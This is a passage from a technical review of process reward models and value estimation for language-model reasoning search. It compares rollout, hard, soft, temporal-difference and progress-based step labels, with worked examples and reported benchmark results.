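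This label depends on a reference proof instead of a completing policy. It looks ahead to the end of that proof, but it penalises a valid step that begins a longer proof of the same conclusion. A rollout label would credit such a step whenever the completing policy finished the longer proof. The training examples may also have been easier to classify than the label's definition suggests. To make an incorrect example, Creswell and Shanahan replaced one supporting statement in a correct step with a random one from the same problem and had their model draw an inference from the result. An evaluator could learn to spot many of these examples by checking whether the statements belong together, without working out whether the step helps to reach the conclusion.

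Lightman and colleagues also collected some information about usefulness. Their instructions define a neutral step as appropriate, reasonable, correct and easy to verify, and a positive step as one that also makes progress towards the solution. But their best way of computing scores treated neutral steps as positive, so the score does not require progress and is mostly a judgement about validity.

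Their early data collection shows what can go wrong when a step only has to be valid to be accepted. At first, annotators rated several candidates for each step, and the solution continued from a random positive candidate, or from a neutral one if none were positive. Many solutions got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that sounded reasonable but made very slow progress. A beam search that scores only validity could get stuck in the same way, because a step that restates the question is hard to mark as wrong.

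### Rollout labels

Researchers can label a step's usefulness without human judgement or reference proofs by having a model try to finish the solution from that step. In *Math-Shepherd*, Shao, Xu and colleagues (2023) define the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer". They estimated this potential by sampling eight continuations, or rollouts, per step from LLemma-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. They labelled about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to problems from MATH, a harder collection.

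The copied outcome label is a rollout label with a single continuation, the rest of the trace itself, so it requires generating no extra text. Sampling eight new continuations for each step of a ten-step trace requires about eighty more completions, but the average of eight outcomes is a less noisy label than a single outcome.

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, reduced the cost with a system called OmegaPRM. It takes a solution with a wrong answer and looks for the first error by binary search:

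1. The completing policy writes eight continuations from the middle of the solution.
2. If at least one reaches the right answer, OmegaPRM treats the first half as sound and looks for the error in the second half. If none does, it looks in the first half.
3. It repeats the procedure on the remaining stretch until that stretch is short enough to count as one step.

For a solution in 16 pieces, this takes four rounds, or 32 continuations instead of 128. In Luo and colleagues' illustration, a quarter of the continuations succeed after step 4, half succeed after step 6, and none succeeds after step 7, so the method marks step 7 as the error. OmegaPRM also stores the continuations in a tree and searches the wrong ones for errors too. With the same computing budget, it produced 15 million labels, while continuing from every step produced 200,000.

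Binary search assumes that success is possible at every point before the first error and at no point after it. This seldom holds for written reasoning, because a language model can notice a mistake and start again, so nearly every prefix has some continuation that reaches the right answer. A prefix may also be sound even if all eight completions from it fail. If the completing policy succeeds one time in ten from a sound prefix, eight attempts all fail with probability $0.9^8 \approx 0.43$. The search then looks for the first error in the steps up to that point and marks a sound step as wrong. Luo and colleagues tried to limit such mistakes by leaving out questions too hard or too easy for their model.

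### Soft and hard labels

Suppose the completing policy succeeds from a prefix with probability $p$, and let $K$ be the number of continuations. A soft label is the fraction of the $K$ continuations that succeed. Its mean is $p$, the value of the prefix for the completing policy. A hard label is 1 if any continuation succeeds and 0 if none does. All $K$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^K$, so the mean of a hard label is

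$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

An evaluator trained on hard labels therefore learns to predict whether at least one of $K$ attempts would succeed. The table gives the mean labels for several values of $p$.

| Mean soft label, $p$ | Mean hard label, $K=4$ | Mean hard label, $K=8$ | Mean hard label, $K=32$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.996 | 1.00 |
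| 0.9 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With $K=8$, prefixes with success rates of 0.1 and 0.5 have mean hard labels of 0.57 and 0.996. Above a success rate of 0.5, nearly all the labels are 1, so they give a search almost no help in choosing between a prefix that succeeds half the time and one that nearly always succeeds. Hard labels are better at separating nearly hopeless prefixes from the rest.

Math-Shepherd trained its evaluator on hard labels, mainly for convenience, since the evaluator could then learn to output one of two tokens, for "has potential" and "no potential". It also compared the labels with its own manual annotations of 160 steps. With a 70-billion-parameter completing policy, hard labels agreed with the human ones 86% of the time at $K=4$ and less often at larger $K$. The formula explains this decline. More attempts make the model more likely to reach the right answer at least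 once from a sound step that it rarely completes, but also from a faulty one. If the model recovers from a faulty step one time in ten, that step gets a positive label in 34% of cases at $K=4$ and in 97% at $K=32$.

Soft labels moved closer to the human annotations as $K$ grew, but Shao and colleagues saw no substantial difference between evaluators trained on soft and hard labels. Luo and colleagues' evaluator, however, classified steps correctly 70.1% of the time with soft labels, 63.3% with hard labels, and 64.2% when trained on preferences between alternative next steps. The results are compatible because Shao and colleagues judged evaluators by how well they picked finished solutions, and an evaluator can pick well among many solutions even if it often misjudges single steps.

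*An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (Sun, Du and colleagues, 2025) addresses the false positives by calling a step correct if the completing policies' estimated success rate after it is more than half their rate from the question alone. Suppose a model solves a question 80% of the time, but only 30% of the time after a certain mistake. An eight-sample hard label would mark the mistake as correct with probability 0.94, but the ratio test would reject it because 30% is only 0.375 of 80%. If the model solves a question only 10% of the time and a sound step leaves the rate at 8%, the ratio is 0.8 and the step passes, while a hard label would reject it about half the time.

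Their estimate of the success rate, however, weights each continuation by its log perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under the completing model. As the formula is written, an improbable success counts for more than a probable one. The unweighted fraction of successful continuations is already an unbiased estimate of the probability of success, so the weighting moves the label away from that probability.

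Thresholds of this kind are still used. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) studies a model that reasons about how to write tests that reveal faults in programs. It labels each step by comparing the step's rollout score with that of the previous prefix. The first step has no earlier step to compare with, so its label depends on whether its success rate is at least 0.5. Labels based on this comparison reflect the change a step makes, so they are close to an advantage.

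### Value as the best of several attempts

The hard-label formula reappears in a definition of value by Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*. They define the value of a prefix as the expected best reward among $N$ independent completions:

$$V_N(s) = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_{1\le i\le N} R_s^{(i)}\Bigr],$$

where $R_s^{(i)}$ is the reward of the $i$-th completion from $s$. If rewards are 1 or 0, the maximum is 1 whenever any completion succeeds, so $V_N(s) = 1-(1-p)^N$. A hard label from $K$ rollouts is a single sample of this quantity with $N=K$. With $N=1$ the definition gives ordinary value, and as $N$ grows it approaches 1 for every prefix from which the policy can succeed at all, as the best-continuation value of Cinquin and colleagues does.

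With right-or-wrong rewards and exact scores, the choice of $N$ cannot affect which prefix ranks higher, because $1-(1-p)^N$ always increases with $p$. $N$ can matter when a network has to average over prefixes it cannot distinguish. Suppose that half the prefixes in one group of similar-looking prefixes always succeed and half always fail, and that every prefix in a second group has a success rate of 0.3. Soft labels average 0.5 in the first group and 0.3 in the second. Eight-sample hard labels average 0.5 and 0.94, which reverses the order. The soft ranking is right for a search that will complete the chosen prefix once, but the hard ranking is right if the search will complete it eight times and can recognise a correct answer.

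When rewards are graded, the better prefix can depend on how many completions are sampled, even if the scores are exact. Suppose completions from prefix A have normally distributed rewards with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.05, while those from B have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. A is the better choice for a single completion. The best of eight normally distributed samples is on average about 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, so with eight completions the expected best reward is about 0.67 from A and 0.78 from B.

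Li and colleagues use this effect in a search. The search samples a few completions from the policy for each of several prefixes and fits a normal curve to the upper tail of each prefix's rewards. It uses the curves to estimate the highest reward each prefix would reach with the full budget, then uses the remaining budget on the most promising prefix. In their example, the reward comes from a reward model, so the estimate is of the highest score that model will give, and the answer with that score may be wrong.

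### Whose success the score forecasts

Every rollout label describes what one completing policy can do. Shao and colleagues found that larger completing models produced labels closer to human judgement. They also found that the labels became markedly worse when they removed the tested questions from the completing model's training data. Presumably a model trained on a question can finish it from most sound prefixes, so its failures are more likely to indicate an error in the prefix.

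Stronger models also create the opposite problem, because they repair more of the mistakes in the partial solutions they complete. Sun and colleagues show a solution with an obvious error in its sixth step that a model still completed with the right answer. A positive label for that step is wrong about the step's correctness, but it accurately predicts that a search using the same model can still reach the right answer.

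The forecast can mislead when the base policy differs from the completing policy. Suppose the completing policy is strong in algebra and succeeds 60% of the time from an algebraic prefix and 30% from a geometric one, while the base policy succeeds 30% of the time from the algebraic prefix and 60% from the geometric one. A perfectly trained evaluator would then steer the search to the geometric prefix every time, even though the completing policy is more likely to succeed from the algebraic one. Sun and colleagues average over two completing models because such estimates vary with a model's abilities and biases. Their average is the forecast for a completing model chosen at random from the two. Averaging the two policies in this example would give both prefixes a score of 0.45.

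A mismatch also develops when the base policy improves after the labels are made. Shao and colleagues used their evaluator to train a 7-billion-parameter model, Mistral-7B, by reinforcement learning. Before this training, choosing among 256 solutions by evaluator score solved 37.3% of 500 MATH problems, compared with 35.1% for a majority vote. Afterwards it solved 41.1%, compared with 42.3% for a majority vote, though it kept a small lead on GSM8K. They conclude that the original evaluator was not good enough to supervise the stronger model. Outdated forecasts and unfamiliar text from the new policy would each produce this pattern, and the experiment does not separate the two.

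The label is based on plain sampling from the completing policy, but a search that uses the same policy samples several next steps and keeps the best. Suppose that one in ten possible next steps leads to certain success and the rest lead to failure. The prefix has a value of 0.1 under plain sampling. A search that samples 16 next steps and scores them perfectly will find a good one with probability $1-0.9^{16} \approx 0.81$. A prefix's value under the completing policy can therefore be far below a search's chance of success, especially when solutions are rare but easy to recognise.

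### Where the forecast ends

Outcome and rollout labels record how the final answer compares with a reference, so nothing that happens after that comparison can affect what the evaluator learns to predict. An evaluator trained on whether programs pass a set of tests learns to predict the test result, not whether the program will work for its users a month later. These labels also require a reference answer, which Luo and colleagues give as a limitation of OmegaPRM.

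An outcome label depends on the reasoning in a trace only through its effect on the final answer. Yet one of Cobbe and colleagues' hand-picked solutions reaches the right answer through flawed reasoning, and their evaluator gave it a low score. Flawed reasoning usually leads to wrong answers, so a network that generalises from other solutions can give such a solution a low score even if its training label would have been 1. This is desirable, but training on final answers does not guarantee it.

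### Process reward models that estimate value

If the model that wrote the traces also completes the prefixes, a PRM trained on soft rollout labels and an ORM trained on copied outcomes are both trained to predict $V^\pi$. They differ only in how noisy their labels are and how much compute the labels take to produce. A PRM trained on hard labels is trained to predict the budget-dependent value $V_K$. All three evaluators are value models, whether they are called PRMs or ORMs.

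The name still affects how people use the scores. A rollout label is attached to one step but describes the whole prefix up to and including that step. If a mistake in step two lowers the success rate from 0.8 to 0.1, a flawless third step still gets a label near 0.1. Luo and colleagues nevertheless multiply the step scores of their soft-label PRM, so one early mistake can count again at every later step. Lightman and colleagues also multiplied step scores, but theirs were probabilities that each step was correct.

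Descriptions of the training data can be unreliable too. In *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) write that Math-Shepherd validates steps with symbolic tools and consistency checks, which would make its labels step-correctness labels. But Shao and colleagues describe only completions and a comparison of final answers. The survey also covers BiRM, which judges the correctness of the steps already written and separately estimates the probability of future success. These two outputs let a search distinguish a sound prefix with poor prospects from a faulty one that the policy will probably repair.

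## Theory: how discounts, bootstrapping and progress rewards change the horizon

Copied outcome labels and rollout labels give a right answer the same credit whether it is three steps away or thirty. With a discount factor below 1, the credit shrinks with distance. If the policy succeeds from a prefix with probability $p$, and every success takes $k$ more steps that each count as one step of delay, the discounted value is

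$$V_\gamma = \gamma^k\, p.$$

With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, a search that ranks prefixes by value can keep one that is a third as likely to succeed as another because it has fewer steps left. A prefix that leads to the right answer 90% of the time but has 20 steps left has a value of $0.9^{20} \times 0.9 \approx 0.11$. A prefix that succeeds 30% of the time but has 3 steps left has a value of $0.9^3 \times 0.3 \approx 0.22$, so the search keeps the second one.

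The order reverses once $\gamma$ exceeds about 0.937. When the success rates are closer together, the discount must be much milder for the more reliable prefix to rank first. With rates of 0.50 and 0.48 at the same two distances, $\gamma$ must exceed about 0.998. The effect of a discount also depends on whether delay is counted in steps or tokens. At 50 tokens per step, a factor of 0.9 per token would leave about half a per cent of the reward after one step.

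As with leaves at equal depth, a discount cannot change the ranking of candidates that have the same number of steps left. Beam search compares prefixes with the same number of steps written, but one may be nearly finished while another has most of its steps left.

Discounting gradually reduces the weight of distant successes, with no fixed distance at which the evaluator's horizon ends. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a success 20 steps away still counts for 12% of its full weight. But a difference of 0.1 in success probability at that distance changes the score by only 0.012, which the evaluator's errors can easily hide.

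Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, use the preference for short solutions deliberately, to train language models to reason more briefly. Their discount acts on the policy during training, and no search is involved, but the trade-off is the same. Let $p(\pi)$ be a policy's success probability and $L(\pi)$ the average length of its successful traces. For $\gamma$ close to 1, the policy's expected discounted reward is approximately

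$$J_\gamma(\pi) \approx p(\pi)\,\bigl[\,1 - (1-\gamma)(L(\pi)-1)\,\bigr].$$

Length affects a policy's score only through the small factor $1-\gamma$. When $\gamma$ is close enough to 1, the best policy is the most accurate one available, and length matters only between equally accurate policies. The threshold depends on the problem. For example, if one policy finishes in two steps and succeeds 80% of the time, while another always succeeds but takes three or four steps with equal probability, the reliable policy scores higher only if $\gamma$ exceeds about 0.86.

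In Ayoub and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average response on GSM8K fell from 218 tokens to 170, while its accuracy stayed at 91.1%. On MATH, its average response fell from 491 tokens to 385, and its accuracy went from 64.8% to 64.6%. The near-equal accuracy partly reflects selection, because they reported the setting with the shortest responses among those that matched the undiscounted run's training accuracy. When they varied the discount for a smaller model, heavier discounting shortened responses further but could also lower accuracy. They discounted only the reasoning tokens. Discounting the whole response instead lowered accuracy on GSM8K by between half a point and one point, partly because the model sometimes dropped zeros from long numbers.

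### Temporal-difference training

Temporal-difference training replaces the final outcome in a prefix's label with the evaluator's own score for a later prefix. In the one-step form, the evaluator $\hat V$ learns to match

$$\hat V(s_t) \leftarrow \gamma\, \hat V(s_{t+1})$$

for an unfinished trace, and only the finished trace has the real outcome, 1 or 0, as its target. Training a model towards its own estimates is called bootstrapping.

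Training an evaluator this way carries the final outcome back to earlier prefixes over repeated passes, even though each update reaches only one step ahead. Suppose a correct four-step trace has no discount, every prefix starts with a score of 0.5, and each pass moves every score all the way to its target. In the first pass, only the score of the finished trace changes, to 1. The three-step prefix then has a target of 1, so its score rises in the second pass. The two-step prefix follows in the third pass and the one-step prefix in the fourth.

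The same thing happens on average when a prefix has many continuations. Suppose that all traces have $T$ steps and that training has settled, so each score equals its average target. Substituting one target into the next gives

$$\hat V(s_t) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\hat V(s_{t+1})] = \gamma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\hat V(s_{t+2})] = \dots = \gamma^{T-t}\,\mathbb{E}[y],$$

where $y$ is the final outcome. The evaluator horizon therefore extends to the end of the trace even though each target refers only to the next prefix. It may fall short in practice if training stops early. After two passes in the example, the one-step and two-step prefixes still have their initial scores, and these contain no information about the outcome.

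An $n$-step target uses the score $n$ steps later, plus any rewards in between. When $n$ reaches the end of the trace, the target is again the copied outcome label, discounted if $\gamma$ is below 1. TD($\lambda$) blends targets of different lengths, and a larger $\lambda$ gives more weight to the longer ones.

In many reinforcement learning problems, bootstrapping pools evidence because different paths lead to the same state. Written traces never merge, since the state is the whole text. In the earlier example, 40 traces share an opening and 10 succeed. Suppose 20 of them continue with step A, and 8 of those succeed, while the other 20 continue with step B, and 2 of those succeed. The one-step targets for the opening are then 0.4 for traces that take step A and 0.1 for those that take step B. Their average is 0.25, the same as with copied labels. If the evaluator could store a separate score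 for every prefix, bootstrapping and copied labels would agree exactly.

Any benefit must therefore come from generalisation. If the network has learned to score similar prefixes accurately, its score for a new prefix can be a less noisy label than the outcome of a single trace. Using these scores as labels can also spread errors, because an inflated score for one kind of prefix becomes the target for the prefixes before it.

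Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *TDRM*, train a PRM with targets of this type, treating each sentence as a step. For an unfinished trace, the target is

$$\tilde v_t = \operatorname{clip}\left(\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k} + \gamma^n \hat V(s_{t+n}),\; 0,\; 1\right),$$

where clipping replaces anything below 0 by 0 and anything above 1 by 1. The step rewards $r$ depend on a correctness label and on length. They lie between 1 and 2 for correct steps and between −10 and 0 for incorrect ones.

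These numbers make it unclear how much the targets reflect later steps. When $n = 1$ and $\hat V$ is a probability, a correct step has a reward of at least 1, so its clipped target is 1 whatever the next prefix's score. For an incorrect step, the next score matters only if it exceeds the penalty. If the formula is applied as written, it would train the evaluator mostly on the steps' correctness labels.

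TDRM's scores change more smoothly from step to step than those of a conventionally trained PRM. The average temporal-difference error, the gap between a score and its one-step target, was 0.174 for TDRM and 0.281 for the conventional PRM. Smoother scores aren't necessarily more accurate, though. A constant score would be perfectly smooth, but the true value of a prefix should fall sharply after a decisive mistake.

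In best-of-1,024 sampling on MATH-500, TDRM reached 58.4% in the runs with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, compared with 56.2% for the conventional PRM and 54.8% for an ORM. The advertised gain of 6.6% is the relative improvement over the ORM, or 3.6 percentage points. In the best-of-128 runs with Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, however, TDRM reached 43.2%, below the conventional PRM's 44.4%.

Increasing the target's lookahead $n$ from 1 to 2 or 3 had no consistent effect on accuracy. For $n$ = 1, 2 and 3, accuracy was 54.2%, 55.4% and 54.2% in best-of-128 sampling, and 58.4%, 56.2% and 56.8% in best-of-1,024. These results would be expected if all three targets led to the same forecast, but best-of-N is a weak test of forecasting because it ranks finished traces. Zhang and colleagues also report gains of up to 23.7% in a greedy tree search, where the evaluator compares unfinished traces.

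### Adding distance or past correctness to the score

A discount makes distant successes count for less without stating how far away they are. Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues (2024), in *ReST-MCTS*, put the distance into the label explicitly. They define $m_k$ as the smallest number of further steps the policy needs to reach the right answer after step $k$, and estimate it from a search tree whose answers they have checked. The value starts at $v_0 = 0$ and changes with each step:

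$$v_k = \max\left(v_{k-1} + \frac{1 - v_{k-1}}{m_k + 1}\,(1 - 2e_k),\; 0\right).$$

Here $e_k$ is 0 if the tree contains a correct answer below the step, and 1 otherwise. A correct step raises the value by $1/(m_k+1)$ of the gap between it and 1, and a wrong step lowers it by the same amount.

On a correct path, the value is the fraction of the solution already written, so the values for a four-step solution are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. If the third step is wrong, the distance stays at 2 and the value falls from 0.5 to about 0.33. The first step of a correct ten-step solution scores only 0.1, even if the policy always succeeds from there. The label depends on the rest of the trace, but the score is not a probability of success.

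It also differs from a discounted value because it depends on the steps already taken. A prefix two steps into a four-step solution scores 0.5, while one eight steps into a ten-step solution scores 0.8, although both are two steps from the answer. The formula even rewards harmless steps that make no progress. If a prefix has a value of 0.5 and needs two more steps, a useful step raises the value to 0.75, and a harmless step that leaves the distance at 2 raises it to 0.67. A second harmless step raises it to 0.78, which is higher than the value after the one useful step.

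Zhang and colleagues report that their tree search was more accurate than best-of-N and Tree of Thoughts with the same search budget. They compared whole systems, so the result does not isolate the effect of including distance in the label.

BiRM instead scores past correctness and future success separately. Chen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals*, combine the two scores as

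$$f(s_t) = g(s_t) + \beta\, h(s_t).$$

The term $g$ summarises the correctness of the steps so far, for example as the product of their scores, and is trained on labels written by the language model DeepSeek-V3. The term $h$ estimates the probability of eventual success and is trained on rollout labels or copied outcomes. The constant $\beta$ sets the balance between them.

The sum takes its form from A\*, a classical search algorithm that ranks paths by the cost so far plus the estimated remaining cost. Adding the probability that past steps are correct to the probability of future success does not give a total cost, and it partly counts mistakes twice, since an earlier mistake usually lowers the chance of success as well. Suppose a sound prefix with poor prospects has $g = 0.9$ and $h = 0.3$, while a flawed but repairable one has $g = 0.2$ and $h = 0.8$. With $\beta = 1$, the sound prefix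 scores 1.2 and the flawed one 1.0, although the flawed one is far more likely to end in the right answer. The flawed prefix ranks higher only when $\beta$ exceeds 1.4.

If $h$ were exact, a search for right answers would therefore do better without $g$. With a trained evaluator, $g$ can help where $h$ is unreliable. Chen and colleagues found that on PRMBench, which tests whether evaluators can find faulty steps, a PRM trained on correctness did better on early steps and a value model did better on later ones. This fits the difference in horizon, since the value model has to predict over more unwritten steps early in a trace.

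In best-of-N sampling with Qwen2.5-7B, BiRM averaged 68.3% over three sets of mathematics problems, compared with 66.3% for the PRM and 64.7% for the ORM. These gains come from better grading of finished traces. Beam search is a more direct test of the forecast. On MATH-500, with a total sampling size of 100, BiRM beat the PRM by 3.8 percentage points and the ORM by 5.0.

### Rewarding the change in value

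A prefix can have a high value because its latest step was good or because it was already promising. Subtracting the value before the step isolates the step's own effect, called its advantage:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s) = V^\pi(s \oplus a) - V^\pi(s).$$

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that process rewards should measure this change, which they call progress. It looks like a local judgement about one step, but both terms are forecasts of the final outcome. Adding up the advantages along a trace of $T$ steps makes this clear, because every intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

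$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} A^\pi(s_t,a_t) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\bigl[V^\pi(s_{t+1}) - V^\pi(s_t)\bigr] = V^\pi(s_T) - V^\pi(s_0) = y - V^\pi(s_0).$$

The value of a finished trace is its outcome $y$. If the values along a trace are 0.4, 0.6, 0.55, 0.9 and 1, the advantages are +0.2, −0.05, +0.35 and +0.1, and they sum to 0.6, the outcome minus the starting value. The first $t$ advantages sum to $V^\pi(s_t) - V^\pi(s_0)$. All prefixes for one question have the same starting value, so ranking them by accumulated advantage gives the same order as ranking them by value. The evaluator horizon of an advantage therefore extends to the end of the trace, as it does for a value.

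Advantages are harder to estimate, though, because each is the difference between two forecasts, and both have errors. With 20 rollouts and a true success rate of 0.5, an estimated value has a standard error of about 0.11. The difference between two independent estimates has a standard error of about 0.16, about three times as large as a real change of 0.05. Training on many prefixes averages out some of this noise.

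Subtracting $V^\pi(s)$ can change the order of steps only when they follow different prefixes, as they can in a beam search. In an example by Setlur and colleagues, the beam holds two prefixes. A candidate step after one lowers the chance of success by 0.05, and a step after the other raises it by 0.20. A search that ranks by $Q^\pi$ keeps the harmful step because it follows the more promising prefix, and drops the prefix from which the policy was making progress.

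Suppose that the values change from 0.60 to 0.55 and from 0.25 to 0.45. If the policy were simply going to complete one of the two prefixes, 0.55 would be the right choice. The case for considering progress is that the search has not finished. A beam full of continuations of one prefix has little variety, and the scores may be wrong. Setlur and colleagues therefore combine value and progress:

$$\text{score}(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) + \alpha\, A^\mu(s,a).$$

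Here $\alpha$ sets the weight of progress, and $\mu$ is a prover policy, used only to measure progress. If the prover is the base policy itself, the improving step scores higher than the other candidate when $\alpha = 0.5$ (0.55 against 0.525) but lower when $\alpha = 0.2$ (0.49 against 0.54).

### Choosing the prover

Setlur and colleagues recommend a prover that differs from the base policy, because on a hard question a weak base policy fails from almost every prefix, so its advantages are close to 0. In reinforcement learning, setting $\mu = \pi$ also makes the combined score equal to $(1+\alpha)Q^\pi(s,a) - \alpha V^\pi(s)$. The second term is the same for every step after a given prefix, so on average it doesn't affect what the policy learns, and the extra reward only rescales the update that outcome rewards would have produced.

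A prover can also be too strong to distinguish useful steps from useless ones. If the base policy only restates the question, a strong prover can solve the problem equally well before and after, so the step's advantage is 0. Many useful steps also have an advantage of 0, because the prover did not need them. Rewarding steps by the strong prover's value $Q^\mu$ is worse, because a restatement then earns a high score. Models that Setlur and colleagues trained this way ended up only rephrasing the question.

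One way to make provers of different strengths is to sample the base policy $K$ times and keep a correct answer if there is one. If the base policy succeeds with probability $p$, this best-of-$K$ prover succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^K$, which is also the formula for hard rollout labels. The table shows the progress of three steps measured with these provers.

| Base policy's success before and after the step | Advantage, $K=1$ | Advantage, $K=4$ | Advantage, $K=32$ |
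|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| 0.30 to 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.00 |

A large $K$ magnifies small improvements on problems the base policy almost never solves, but it erases differences between prefixes from which that policy already does fairly well. In experiments with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, $K = 4$ worked best in beam search at every beam size tested, ahead of both weaker and stronger provers.

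A prover's usefulness depends on more than its strength. Setlur and colleagues derive a lower bound on how much one reinforcement learning update improves the base policy. The bound rises with the variance of the prover's advantages across the steps that the base policy might take, and falls if the two disagree about which steps are good. A prover weaker than the base policy can therefore have high variance and still agree with it enough to be useful. When they used Gemma models as each other's provers, the 9-billion-parameter model was a better prover for the 27-billion-parameter model than the larger model itself. The derivation assumes exact values, so it explains how this can happen but doesn't predict which prover will work best for a trained evaluator.

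A best-of-$K$ prover needs no separate evaluator, because its values can be computed from the base policy's with the formula above, as Setlur and colleagues do. The combined score therefore depends only on two forecasts of the base policy's success, one before the step and one after it. Using the prover changes how strongly the search favours steps that improve the chance of success over those where the chance is already high.

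### What process advantage verifiers gained

Setlur and colleagues call evaluators trained to predict the prover's advantages process advantage verifiers (PAVs). They tested beam search with the combined score on MATH, using Gemma models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters as base policies. With equal test-time compute, this search was more than 8% more accurate than best-of-N sampling with an ORM. The paper's abstract reports that it needed 1.5 to 5 times less compute, but the results section reports 10 times less for the two smaller models and 5 times less for the largest to match the ORM's best-of-128 accuracy.

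This comparison changes both the search algorithm and the score, but two others partly separate their effects. With beam search, adding the advantage term to $Q^\pi$ made the search 8 times as compute-efficient. With best-of-128 sampling, replacing the ORM with the combined score raised the 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy by about 4%. The second gain cannot come from better exploration, because best-of-N generates all its traces before scoring any.

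In another experiment, Setlur and colleagues compared how well the combined score and $Q^\pi$ alone predicted, at every step of a trace, whether the base policy would reach the right answer. The combined score made fewer errors, especially early in the trace. This could not happen with an exact $Q^\pi$, since the true probability of success is already the best possible basis for that prediction. The advantage term must therefore have compensated for errors in the trained estimate of $Q^\pi$, which suggests that part of the benefit comes from this correction, in addition to any effect on exploration.

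Rewarding progress also helped when training the base policies by reinforcement learning. Accuracy was more than 6% higher than with outcome rewards alone, and the policies needed only a fifth to a sixth as many samples to reach the same level. The 2-billion-parameter model was the best prover for both base policies tested, although each soon overtook it during training.

### Relative progress and ranked steps

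Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GenPRM*, measure progress by a ratio. They complete each prefix between 32 and 128 times, with more completions for harder questions, and divide the success rate after the step by the rate before it. A step counts as correct if

$$P_t = \frac{\hat V(s_t \oplus a_t)}{\hat V(s_t)} \ge 0.8.$$

The test in GenPRM resembles the ratio test of Sun and colleagues, but it compares the success rate after a step with the rate just before that step, whereas Sun and colleagues compare it with the rate from the question alone. This difference matters when success declines gradually. If each of five steps multiplies the success rate by 0.85, all five pass the test in GenPRM, although together they reduce the rate to 44% of its initial level. The fifth step fails the test of Sun and colleagues, which requires the rate to stay above half its initial level.

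On ProcessBench, evaluators trained on these labels reached an F1 score of 75.2, against 73.2 with ordinary hard labels. (F1 here combines accuracy at finding errors with accuracy at recognising error-free solutions.) Labels based on the difference between the success rates before and after a step, rather than their ratio, gave 74.1 to 74.3. The strictest rule, which accepts a step only if the estimated success rate doesn't fall, did worst, with 72.3. Sampling noise is a plausible reason, because when a harmless step leaves the true success rate unchanged, the estimate after it will be lower than the estimate before it about half the time.

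The evaluator in GenPRM writes an analysis and a short program to check each step before judging it. To prepare its training data, Zhao and colleagues also had a language model judge the steps, and they discarded every solution in which a judgement disagreed with a progress label, about 51% of the total. This removed many of the cases in which validity and progress differ, such as a valid step that brings the solution no closer to a correct answer, so the evaluator had few examples from which to learn the difference.

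*Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings* (Li, 2024) trains an evaluator to rank steps by their action values, using a loss that compares steps with one another instead of classifying each one separately. It reports better results than classification-based PRMs across several base policies and benchmarks. Because the ranking is by action value, the evaluator horizon again extends to the final answer. A correct ranking is sufficient for beam search, which uses only the order of the candidates, but a score such as $Q^\pi + \alpha A^\mu$ also depends on how far apart the values are, which a ranking does not determine.

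## Experiments that compare training labels

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues found that outcome and step labels led to similar rates of wrong final answers on GSM8K, and that outcome labels needed far less annotation. At each step, the evaluator trained only on outcome labels agreed more often with the step-correctness label (85% of the time) than with the outcome label (77%). They suspected that it is easier for a model to recognise a correct step than to work out the final answer.

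On that reading, an outcome-trained evaluator's scores reflect less of what happens after the prefix than its labels do. But an evaluator that predicted each prefix's chance of success exactly could produce the same pattern. Suppose sound prefixes succeed 80% of the time and faulty ones 5% of the time, and any score above 0.5 counts as a prediction of "correct". An evaluator that returned these exact probabilities would match every step label, but only 80% of the outcome labels on sound prefixes and 95% on faulty ones, because outcomes depend partly on chance.

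Lightman and colleagues found in 2023 that step labels had a clear advantage over outcome labels on MATH. When choosing among 1,860 solutions per problem, their PRM picked a correct answer for 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for their ORM and 69.6% for a majority vote. The PRM and ORM had been trained on different solutions, so the researchers also trained smaller evaluators on identical solutions, using labels from the large PRM instead of people. Step labels again produced better evaluators, even when compared with outcome labels that counted a solution as correct only if the large PRM found no error in it.

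These comparisons mainly ranked finished solutions, which need no forecast.

### Three labels for the same solutions

Yu and colleagues compared three kinds of training label in a beam search. They fine-tuned Llama2-7B on GSM8K and on the Game of 24, then sampled 100 solutions to every training question, which gave 747,300 solutions for GSM8K and 90,000 for the game. They trained three evaluators on these solutions, changing only the labels. The first learned from copied outcome labels, the second from step-correctness labels, and the third from labels that are positive only if a step is correct and helps to reach the answer.

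For the Game of 24, a program labeled each step. It marked a step as correct if the arithmetic was right and the numbers were available, and as helpful if the step was part of a solution found by enumeration. For GSM8K, GPT-4 was given the right answer and labeled each step as correct, incorrect or unnecessary. Unnecessary steps counted as correct but not as helpful. On a sample of 116 solutions, GPT-4 agreed with each of three human annotators 86% or 87% of the time, and the annotators agreed with one another 88% to 91% of the time.

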